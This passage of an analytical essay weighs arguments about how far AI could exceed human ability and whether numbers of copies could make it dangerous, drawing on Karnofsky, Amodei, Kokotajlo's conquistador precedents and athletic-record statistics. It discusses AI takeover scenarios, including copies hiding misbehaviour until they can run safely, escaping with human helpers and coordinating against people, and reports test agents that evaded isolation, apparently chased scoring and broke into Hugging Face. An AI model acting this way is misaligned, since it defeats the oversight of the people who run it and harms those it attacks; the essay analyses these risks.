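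The benefits of intelligence clearly don't disappear within the top 1 per cent, but some of the results depend on competition. In the highest quarter of that group, 3 per cent got tenure at one of the top 50 American universities, against 0.4 per cent in the lowest quarter. When hundreds of people apply for one job, a very slightly better candidate may get it every time, so a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in careers. Patents are better evidence, because one person's patent usually doesn't prevent someone else from getting another.

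Sotala's answer to the second question depends on how an AI would get feedback. Chess players spend more time predicting grandmasters' moves in published games than playing live opponents, and they check each prediction against the move the grandmaster made. An AI could similarly learn about people by predicting what someone said next in a recorded conversation and checking. He thinks it could master software security and mathematics largely without contact with the outside world, whereas physics would probably require new experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that real-world learning is slow therefore applies mainly where nobody has recorded the necessary data.

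He concludes, fairly cautiously, that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for every possibility, but that it might react and revise its plans faster than its human opponents. He sees a "reasonable chance" that AI would substantially outperform humans in many areas. How quickly this happened would depend on progress in hardware and algorithms, and it could be very fast if AI systems mainly needed to run larger simulations, and more of them at once. He says it is unclear how much better AI would be at prediction. He also leaves out how people might use other AI systems to detect and respond to a dangerous one, which could greatly affect the outcome.

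### The AI Futures Project's reply

Most of these arguments are older than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to it directly. The project, which forecasts AI development, expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. It accepts that some areas have irreducible error but adds, "We just see no reason to place this at the human level."

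The project argues that earlier observers would have placed the limit too low. In 1980, Narayanan and Kapoor might have said that professional pundits were about as good as forecasters could get. In 2010 they might have chosen individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without special tools. The project thinks today's choice, teams with simple tools, will probably look just as premature. It compares the claim of a ceiling to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. It also notes that each supposed genius eventually loses the top spot to a greater one.

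The project builds on Alexander's point about evolution and forecasting contests by adding that people may have kept evolving higher intelligence over the last 10,000 years in response to farming. If so, they were not at the limit before then, and it would be strange if so short a period of evolution had taken them exactly there.

People are better than machines at learning to drive. Narayanan and Kapoor use the two decades that developers spent on self-driving cars to argue that AI learns slowly in the real world. The project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so any limit on how fast something can learn to drive must allow for at least that speed. AI systems have needed more data than people do. Here human performance is useful as a minimum, since it proves that learning this fast is possible.

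The weak part of the reply is the claim that it would be a coincidence for the limit to be at the human level. For people to be at the limit, the task limit doesn't have to match human ability exactly. It only has to be no higher than what people can reach:

best human performance = whichever is lower, the task limit or what human brains and tools allow.

People can play noughts and crosses as well as it can be played, though evolution never rewarded anyone for playing it. They may also be able to forecast an election with plenty of good polls as well as it can be forecast. The arguments about the brain don't account for these limits, which come from the task itself.

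The history of forecasting is better evidence because it is about the task itself. It shows that people have repeatedly found room for improvement, though it can't show how much is left. The project more or less concedes this, saying that forecasting can probably still improve but "may not" improve by very much, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. The two sides are closer, at least on forecasting, than the titles of their essays suggest.

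### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about a single scale of intelligence apply to Yudkowsky's diagram too. If they are right, it may make no sense to say that AI could be far above humans.

The AI Futures Project responds with *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines* (2017) by Garfinkel and others, the joke paper that Alexander used against Pinker. The project gives its own versions of the joke: whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight, and whether a person standing on top of a train is larger than either the person or the train. Sensible people ignore these puzzles and say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

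Like Alexander's cruise ship, the jumbo jet shows that one thing can greatly exceed another even when the concept used to compare them has several dimensions. The person on the train is also a good joke about comparing AI with people who use AI, since the person and the train together are always at least as large as the train alone.

But a jumbo jet is bigger than a person whether we measure length, weight or bulk. Present AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others, and Genewein and colleagues say future progress may be just as uneven. Whether such a system is "smarter" depends on how much weight each ability gets. The parody also relies on a machine we already know is possible, so it won't convince someone who doubts that a vastly better persuader could exist. And it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that power matters more than intelligence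 when we judge AI's effects.

Genewein and colleagues use a single scale, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle represent, giving more weight to simpler tasks. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, although no real computer could run it exactly.

An average answers the complaint that a single scale makes no sense, but it is not much use for judging a particular danger. A system could raise its average greatly by getting better at mathematics, chess and many other tasks while remaining no better than a human at talking strangers into sabotage.

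### How much headroom a given task has

The same difficulty affects the whole view, because we can have good arguments that better minds are possible without knowing how much better they would be at any one task. Genewein and colleagues run into this problem when they list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light, many experiments have to run in real time, and some problems take impractical amounts of computation. They acknowledge that knowing these limits doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing.

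Those who expect large headroom can fairly say that, without other evidence, we shouldn't assume the best human result is the best possible. So we shouldn't accept premise 1 of the ceiling argument just because no human has done better, but we can't estimate the danger from this point alone.

Suppose the best con artist in the world can talk one stranger in a thousand into sabotaging a waterworks. The best possible persuader might manage two in a thousand, or five hundred. If it's two, an AI would be dangerous mainly because it could talk to so many people. If it's five hundred, a single conversation with the right employee would be alarming. Which number is closer to the truth depends on how people respond to persuasion, and we can't infer that from the speed of neurons or the width of the birth canal.

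## The view that AI can be dangerous without exceeding the best humans

Some authors reject premise 2 of the ceiling argument, that a catastrophe would take performance well beyond that of the best humans. They think the number of AI systems can matter more than their skill, for AI danger in general and not just in persuasion, so how far AI could surpass the best humans at any one task makes little difference to how dangerous it could be.

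Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could be dangerous even if it could do only what a person can do working remotely from a computer. He thinks people would be in serious trouble if such AI turned on them, because there could be so many of these systems. The post also describes a scenario from Bostrom, in which a vastly superhuman AI hacks computers everywhere, manipulates people and develops weapons that overpower human armies, but Karnofsky's argument does not depend on it.

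### How many copies could run

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates how many, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that a human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

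copies that could run for a year = 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million.

Karnofsky rounds the number of AI copies to 300 million. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 300 million copies running non-stop would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

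The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing power used to train the system and the computing power needed to run a copy, and both figures are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and replacing only that figure with hers would leave about 32 million copies. But he also chose a fairly low figure for training, and he says her central assumptions would give more copies overall. If better methods let developers train the same system with a hundredth of the computing power, more companies could afford to do it, but each would have enough to run only about 3 million copies.

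Karnofsky treats this as only the starting population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, which might soon bring their number into the billions. He expects each copy to have skills like those of a highly paid scientist, engineer or financial trader. Their earnings are harder to predict than their number, since traders and engineers are well paid partly because they are scarce. A thousand copies might make a fortune on the markets, but a hundred million would be competing with one another.

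### What the copies would have to do

Karnofsky assumes in this post, without arguing for it, that AI systems would want to attack people and would coordinate, and he asks whether they could win. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would worry about those people even though they could never come here.

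Unlike the inhabitants of another planet, the AI copies would run on computers that people could switch off. Karnofsky answers that the copies would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property that human allies had bought or rented for them. He also doubts that keeping the number of copies small would help for long, because one escaped copy with a few human helpers could become many if plenty of computing power is for sale.

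A more serious difficulty is that the copies might not all be on the same side. If 300 million copies work faithfully for thousands of rival companies and governments, many of them would be available for defence. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new weapons. He thinks it fails if AI systems share goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate against us. He is right, but the argument then depends at least as much on the copies cooperating as on their number.

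### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came up with the best-known image for the argument from numbers, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which is mostly about the benefits of AI, describes this country as millions of copies of one system, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and able to work separately or together. Two million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 20 million people.

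Extra copies of an AI help little with a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, but a faster copy finishes it sooner. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have both many copies and greater speed.

Amodei returned to the image of a country of geniuses in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to describe the risks of AI. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million geniuses is about to appear, and that it can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. The adviser would have to consider whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its inhabitants, and whether a dictator might control it. Fortune (2026) summarised this as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which would keep each inhabitant within the human range, but Amodei describes them all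 as "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner.

This makes his country a less useful test of premise 2 than Karnofsky's copies, because anyone who accepts the ceiling claim can deny that such inhabitants are possible. But the adviser would still worry if the 50 million were only as good as ordinary working scientists, because there would be far more of them than any government employs.

### Small forces that took empires

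A large population of copies could still begin with no land, no army and very little money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, looked for historical cases of groups that started with little and gained great power. He published three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a post for AI Impacts.

He was answering people who thought an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. One version of this view, which he calls the China argument, is that China is far more capable than any individual and still can't take over the world, so an AI would also have to be far more capable than any individual to do so.

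Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. He got into its capital, Tenochtitlan, by asking for an audience with the emperor, then took him hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city's people rebelled and drove him out, but in 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, and won.

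Francisco Pizarro used similar methods against the larger Inca empire, beginning in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese troops, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to diplomatic and strategic skill and to technology that was better, but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, and he thinks the Spaniards' experience of earlier conquests made the difference. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to be stronger than everybody at once.

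The role of Cortés's allies can also be used as an argument against Kokotajlo. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan, so it might be fairer to say that some of the peoples of Mexico overthrew others with Spanish help. In the written discussion of the talk, one participant pointed out that these peoples were already hostile to one another and looking for allies. The Spaniards also left most local rulers in place for years after the conquest. Kokotajlo can accept all this, since winning allies is central to his account. But it means an AI would need large numbers of people, or other AI systems, with their own reasons to join it. Cortés's allies didn't know that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and dominate them too, whereas anyone an AI tried to recruit could read about what happened to those allies.

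Kokotajlo imagines a less obvious kind of alliance, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. The advisers gradually become the real rulers, without anyone having to decide to side with AI against humanity.

### Disease, weapons and luck

In the longest argument in the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the American empires fell. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett added that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

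Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés seized the emperor before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He argued that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, a force that began 10,000 times smaller would still have been 1,000 times smaller. Barnett rejected this calculation, arguing that a society that loses most of its people and leaders also loses its ability to organise. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

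He probably gave up the caveat too easily. The Inca civil war clearly helped Pizarro, whatever caused it. The caveat also weakens his argument only slightly, since wars and epidemics are common enough that an AI could wait for one.

Another commenter quoted a military historian who thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology, and that any one of horses, steel or disciplined formations would probably have been decisive. If so, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are weak evidence about what a slight advantage can do. But Kokotajlo says in the discussion of his talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that Cortés's men came close to being wiped out several times. The same historian says that nothing else afloat in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships, so even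 Afonso, whose case involved no plague or civil war, may have had a very large advantage at sea.

Kokotajlo also had to show that he hadn't chosen only successful cases. He points out that his three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar third case, and found Afonso in about 20 minutes. This shows that there was another success, but not how many attempts failed. When someone asked him about failures, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar, and added that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro as well.

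We can't estimate the probability of AI takeover from three successes and a guess about the failures. But the cases count against the idea that a group has to start out stronger than everyone it hopes to rule. Cortés had no superhuman abilities and started with very few men.

### Why the most intelligent people aren't in charge

Cortés won partly by gaining control of an emperor whom others obeyed. This fits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's objection, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, that intelligence isn't power. Patel argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anybody believes that, so the definition must describe something other than intelligence. Patel suspects that strategy games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because designers made these games to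 reward clever reasoning, whereas real power depends largely on authority.

This is a good objection to the idea that a lone AI could outwit the world. It doesn't depend on the ceiling claim, because it would apply even to an AI far above the human range. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly focus on power.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people benefit from intelligence by hiring intelligent people. It calls intelligence necessary but not sufficient for power, and says that computers will get goals from their users and can hire both people and other AI systems. The example of Stalin also doesn't show that intelligence is of little use to rulers. Rulers are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries because charisma, ambition and luck matter too, and someone who is exceptional in all of these will seldom also be the best physicist.

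Patel argues instead that automated firms will outcompete everybody else in the ordinary capitalist way. This is much closer to Karnofsky's argument than to a refutation of it. A firm with a million AI workers has legal standing, customers and a bank account from the start, so it doesn't have to seize authority. Whether it is dangerous depends on who controls it and what they want.

### Shared mistakes and slow experiments

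Copies of an AI that carry out an attack may all make the same mistake. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working. If 500 copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If all 500 have the same idea, and so succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1 per cent.

Real copies would fall between these extremes. Their owner can give them different instructions, and Amodei expects some groups of copies to have extra training for particular tasks. Shared mistakes can also hurt defenders. If a company uses the same model to write and check its software, the model may miss the flaws it tends to introduce.

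Physical work is a more dependable limit on how much AI can speed things up. Amodei says we should ask how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts it to just over 13 months. If the waiting takes five of the ten years, the same speedup cuts the project only to just over five years.

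Amodei guesses that AI could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could make 100 years' worth in one. He also thinks intelligence gradually finds ways around the obstacles to faster progress, for instance by inventing experiments that don't need live animals. The copies would lack bodies, but he notes that people already do many things for someone they have never met. An AI could pay people to act for it, although it would first have to get the money and avoid arousing suspicion.

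These delays protect us best against plans that need factories, laboratories or many willing people. They protect us much less against attacks on software, where the copies can do nearly all the work themselves. Defenders face delays too, since somebody has to install each fix on the machines that need it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

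Karnofsky assumed that AI systems would coordinate. In this case, hundreds of them did, even though their operator had tried to keep them apart. Their coordination did not require hatred of humanity, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was being scored.

The incident is weaker evidence about the effect of numbers alone. About 700 agents took part, and nobody reran the attack with only ten, so we don't know whether the other 690 made it possible, made it faster or just duplicated work. The incident also doesn't show that agents of ordinary human ability would have been enough, because these agents may have been better at hacking than most human professionals. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't take part, so even agents from the same test didn't all behave alike.

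It also leaves open whether a group like this could cause a catastrophe. The agents broke into one company over about three days, while running on computers that OpenAI could switch off. They didn't have to survive a determined effort to stop them, or win the kind of human support that Cortés relied on. But OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Karnofsky's copies would be trying to avoid notice, though they would need to do so for much longer.

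## What a record-holder tells us about the limit of a skill

What any one copy of an AI could do depends on how far skill can go, no matter how many copies run. People tend to judge this by the most gifted person they can think of. In arguments about intelligence, that person is often John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on the atomic bomb and early computers. Some people mention him to show how much a mind can do, and others to suggest that no mind could do much more.

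Von Neumann shows that his own level of ability is possible, and how widely ability varies among people whose brains look much alike. But we can learn little from his example about the task limit. He would have been the quickest person in the room whether no possible mind could do mathematics much better than he did, or far better minds were possible but couldn't fit inside a human skull.

Someone who hears about von Neumann for the first time should raise their estimate of what is possible, or keep it the same if they already expected such people to exist, but they have no reason to lower it. Evidence of a limit has to come from many top performers together, for example if their scores are nearly the same.

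### The fastest possible runner

Running is a good place to look for this crowding, because huge numbers of people have tried to run fast and officials have timed them. Statisticians study these times with extreme-value theory, which uses the most extreme observations so far to estimate how extreme the next ones could be. Insurers use the same theory to estimate the damage from events such as burst dykes.

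The method starts with runners who beat some high threshold speed. Of these, the share who beat it by at least x is roughly

(1 + shape × x ÷ scale)^(−1 ÷ shape).

The scale measures how spread out the speeds above the threshold are, and the shape describes how quickly they thin out. If the shape is negative, the share falls to zero at a finite speed, which is the estimated limit:

fastest possible speed = threshold − scale ÷ shape.

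In an invented example, the threshold is 36 km/h (100 metres in 10 seconds), the scale is 0.35 km/h and the shape is −0.2. The limit is then 36 + 1.75 = 37.75 km/h, or 9.54 seconds. With a shape of −0.1, the limit would be 39.5 km/h, or 9.11 seconds, and with a shape of zero or more there would be no limit. A small error in the shape can therefore change the limit greatly, and statisticians have to estimate the shape from the fastest few per cent of times.

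*Records in athletics through extreme-value theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2008) applied this method to 28 athletics events, using each athlete's personal best. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Smeets, 2011) applied it to sprinters' times up to June 2008. *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017), a bachelor's thesis, extended the 2008 paper's data, which ended in April 2005, by twelve years and also lists that paper's results. The newest estimates are in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025).

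| Estimated limit | Men's 100 m | Women's 100 m | Men's marathon | Women's marathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | 9.29 s | 10.11 s | 2:04:06 | 2:06:35 |
| Einmahl and Smeets | 9.51 s | 10.33 s | – | – |
| Gruisen | 9.55 s | 10.29 s | 1:59:55 | 2:15:17 |
| Einmahl and He | 9.56 s | 10.34 s | – | – |
| Fastest official time | 9.58 s | 10.49 s | 1:59:30 | under 2:10 |

The estimated limit for the men's 100 metres got slower as the data improved, even though Usain Bolt ran faster in 2009 than anyone in the original sample. The 2008 study used 970 personal bests, while Einmahl and He used 25,244 times by 5,618 men. They estimated the shape parameter at about −0.20, compared with −0.11 in the earlier study. They think Bolt's record can be improved by only about 0.02 seconds, and they give 9.49 seconds as a cautious bound on the fastest possible time.

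In the men's marathon, by contrast, runners have beaten the predicted limit. Tilburg University, where Einmahl and Magnus worked, announced that men could hope to improve the record by no more than 49 seconds. Dennis Kimetto had beaten their limit by 2014, and in April 2026 Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London, 4 minutes and 36 seconds faster than the limit and, according to Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, 65 seconds faster than the previous record. Sawe's time was also faster than Gruisen's limit for men, though inside Gruisen's 95 per cent interval. Gruisen's limit for women was much less accurate. It allowed only eight seconds of improvement on Paula Radcliffe's 2003 record, with an interval that stopped at 2:12:57, but Ruth Chepngetich ran under 2:10 in Chicago in 2024.

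An earlier version of Einmahl and Magnus's paper, *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), restricts their estimates to the knowledge, equipment and drug rules at the time, so the estimates don't rule out faster times under later conditions. Marathon shoes have since changed, and NBC Sports (2026) credits the new ones with part of the recent progress. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) includes the shoes in an extreme-value model to estimate how much they help.

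At best, statistics on human records estimate the limit for humans under present conditions. A new shoe can move that limit by minutes, and a machine can far exceed it. Bolt averaged 37.6 km/h over his 100 metres, but a family car on a motorway goes more than three times as fast, which nobody could have predicted from sprint times. An AI might turn out to be more like a better shoe or more like a car, and we can't tell which from human records.

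The method can also fail to find a limit that plainly exists. Gruisen gave no limit for the long jump because he couldn't rule out a shape parameter of zero or more, which would mean there was no finite limit. He suspects that wind distorted the outdoor results.

### Villages, cities and the whole world

The AI Futures Project uses record-holders to argue that human skill has not reached a ceiling. The best of 100 villagers will lose to the best person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best person in the world, so a growing population keeps producing greater outliers. The project thinks human talent has a long tail, meaning that people far above average are less rare than one might expect. It asks whether someone who knew only their own village could have predicted anyone as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

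How much better the best performer gets as the population grows depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ability. If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), as adult height roughly does, the expected best of 100 people is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. A world ten times as populous as ours would add only another third of a standard deviation.

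A Pareto distribution, which describes large fortunes fairly well, gives a very different result. If its exponent is 2, a quarter as many people reach twice any given level, and the best person's level grows with the square root of the population. Increasing the population from 100 to a million multiplies the best person's level by about 100, and increasing it from a million to eight billion multiplies that level by about another 90.

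Suppose instead that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The expected best is about 99.0 in the village and 99.9999 in the city. The city's champion beats the village's and the world's champion beats both, but nobody gets past 100. We would see one champion after another overtaken even though the task had a hard limit just above their scores. Sprinting looks more like this than like a Pareto distribution, since the shape parameter of its tail is negative.

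We can't use intelligence tests to learn whether the distribution of talent has a thin or heavy tail, because testers adjust IQ scores to fit a normal curve. A score three standard deviations above average shows how rare a person is, but not how much more they can do than other people.

Records also fall when nobody is getting better. If every year's best performance comes from the same distribution, the tenth year has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth year a one in a hundred chance. Adding up these chances (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) gives about five records in a century, counting the first year's. *Statistics of records* calculates how much improvement this effect alone would produce and finds real progress in only 20 to 50 per cent of the world-record disciplines it examines.

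The project's point about tools is stronger. It says we can't be sure whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, who played in the early twentieth century, but that McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them. Anyone who inferred a limit from Cobb's era would have been wrong about McGwire, for much the same reason Einmahl and Magnus were wrong about Sawe.

The population argument is a good reason to doubt that a village's champion is as good as anyone could be. It is less useful for world record-holders, because they are already the best of several billion people. Whether a machine could do far better than all of them depends on how machines differ from people, which we can't learn by imagining a larger population.

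### What a long-standing record is worth

A record that has stood for twenty years is good evidence that it is near the limit of the task only if someone would probably have broken it had much better performance been possible.

An invented example shows how weak it can be. Someone starts with even odds between two hypotheses. One is that the record is near the task limit. The other is that it is near a human-specific limit only, with plenty of room above it for something that isn't human. If the record is near the task limit, the chance of twenty years without progress is 0.9. If only humans are stuck, the chance is still 0.7, because people who have reached their own limit stop improving too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the record is near the task limit becomes

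(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

Two decades of failure have raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.56. To change it more, we would need evidence that is likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under the other.

If a machine suddenly beat the human record by a wide margin, that would be strong evidence that the record was not near the limit of the task. We might put the chance of such a jump at 0.01 if the record was near the task limit, since it would almost certainly require a measurement error, and at 0.2 if the record reflected only a human limit. Starting from even odds, the probability that the record was near the task limit then falls to about 0.05. If a person breaks the record by a wide margin under the same conditions, it can't have been near the human-specific limit either. In either case, we still don't know how close the new record is to the limit.

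It can be hard to say how surprising a wide margin is. Chepngetich beat the old world record by nearly two minutes, and commentators argued over whether to believe her time. Mabe and Smith (2026), in *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, tried to predict the 2024 winning time in Chicago from the best women's times there since 1998. They put the chance of a winner under 2:10 at about 1.1% if those times had improved along a straight line, and about 25% if the trend changed in 2016, the year before Nike introduced its Vaporfly shoes.

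The same choice has an even larger effect on the estimated limit. The probability that the best possible time was under 2:10 is about 0.03 with a straight line and about 0.98 with a change of trend. Mabe and Smith find strong evidence for a change, though not necessarily in 2016, and they see no reason to dispute the record. They contrast it with the times of Chinese women runners in 1993, which looked much less plausible in a similar analysis. Finishing times can show whether a performance was as far out of line as it seemed, though not whether the runner took drugs.

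A record can also look much safer than it is. Tilburg University's announcement described the javelin records as "unbeatable", at least on paper. Barbora Špotáková broke the women's record in 2008, the year the final article appeared.

### Which performances people hear about

Athletics has stopwatches, wind gauges and official lists, but for most skills relevant to AI danger, people rely on reputation, which is a poor measure of ability.

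In a favourite story about von Neumann, someone asks him how far a fly travels as it shuttles between two approaching bicycles until they meet. The quick method is to multiply the fly's speed by the time the bicycles take to meet, and the slow one is to add up an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips. He answers at once, and when the person who set the puzzle says he must have known the trick, he replies that he simply summed the series. This may well have happened, but people repeat it because it is a good story, and they would have forgotten a version in which he took half a minute.

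Luck inflates records too. The fastest of 25,000 sprints was probably run by somebody very fast on a very good day, so it overstates what even that person can do reliably. A single spectacular deception from history has the same problem as an example, because we don't hear about similar attempts that failed.

Other selection effects make the limit of human skill look lower than it is. Only people who try something can set a record, and the gifted person whom Chollet imagined living 10,000 years ago never had the chance to try mathematics. Some people also have good reasons to stay off official lists. For example, the world's most successful con artist may be someone whose victims still haven't noticed the fraud. Before treating a record as the best that people can do, we should ask how many people tried, how hard they tried, and whether their results were recorded.

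### How wide the human range is

Von Neumann's example also bears on how much people differ in ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes the narrow human band in Yudkowsky's diagram, arguing that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. In a 1957 study, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while somebody scored 100.

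AI Impacts also measures the range of human skill by how long machines took to cross it. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat a player near the very top until 1994. AI Impacts admits that most of the examples are board games, and progress may be quicker elsewhere.

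Two people with nearly the same brain can produce very different amounts of work, because small differences between them can multiply. Suppose research takes six separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem and finishing the paper, and a researcher's output is proportional to the product of all six. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each will produce about eleven times as much (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4).

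But some evidence for a wide range of human ability is circular. Even if the range were narrow, most people would fail at a task that only the best could do. Einstein's discovery of general relativity therefore doesn't show that the range is enormous, even though an ordinary person couldn't have contributed to it, because people choose such examples for being at the edge of what any human has done.

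Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, gives a reason to expect people's abilities to vary, even if the human brain is hard to improve on. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations while natural selection removes old ones, so a spread of ability always remains. Grace compares people to rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds because some have a broken fuel tank. Repairing a slow one might take an afternoon, but developing rocket cars from the first cars took about two centuries. Similarly, the smartest humans may have the same brain design as everyone else, with fewer defects.

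If Einstein's advantage over an ordinary person came mostly from having fewer genetic faults, the small genetic differences between them would be evidence of how much fixing faults helps, not how much a new design could. That would weaken the argument that uses those differences to infer large headroom above human ability.

The most intelligent person so far may still have had many unhelpful genetic variants. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, each with an even chance of holding the more helpful variant, and that their effects simply add up. The average person would have 5,000 helpful variants, with a standard deviation of 50. The best of eight billion people, at 6.4 standard deviations above average, would have about 5,320. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate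 Star Codex, 2017) reports that the physicist Stephen Hsu reached a figure of that size for what genetic engineering could ultimately do. Alexander says the figure sounds absurd, and the effects surely don't add up that neatly. But the arithmetic is a good reason not to assume that the best human so far is close to the best possible human.

Alexander's post mainly puzzles over how to reconcile Yudkowsky's diagram, which he found convincing, with the decades computers had taken to get from mediocre to brilliant human play. Harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but he didn't see why the differences should be so large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

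Alexander suggests that brains are badly suited to chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. She has to build a calculator out of blocks, and it is extremely slow however good the computer is. Poor chess players might likewise be using a tiny part of what their brains can do. As an objection to this idea, Alexander points out that driving uses abilities the brain evolved for, yet self-driving cars had still got stuck somewhere between the worst and best human drivers. He also considers whether machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their overall performance stays within the human range for years.

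Lastly, he suggests that the range of human ability really is immense. On a made-up scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. As very rough support, he mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. A large chimpanzee's brain is about 500 cubic centimetres, so the spread among the men is not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of their brains and the chimpanzee's.

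A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that computers and people so often seem evenly matched because we only compare them when both have a chance. For example, nobody holds contests between people and computers at filling in spreadsheets. This probably explains part of the pattern, but not why chess programs took forty years to cross the range of human skill once the contests had begun.

### Speed of progress and room at the top

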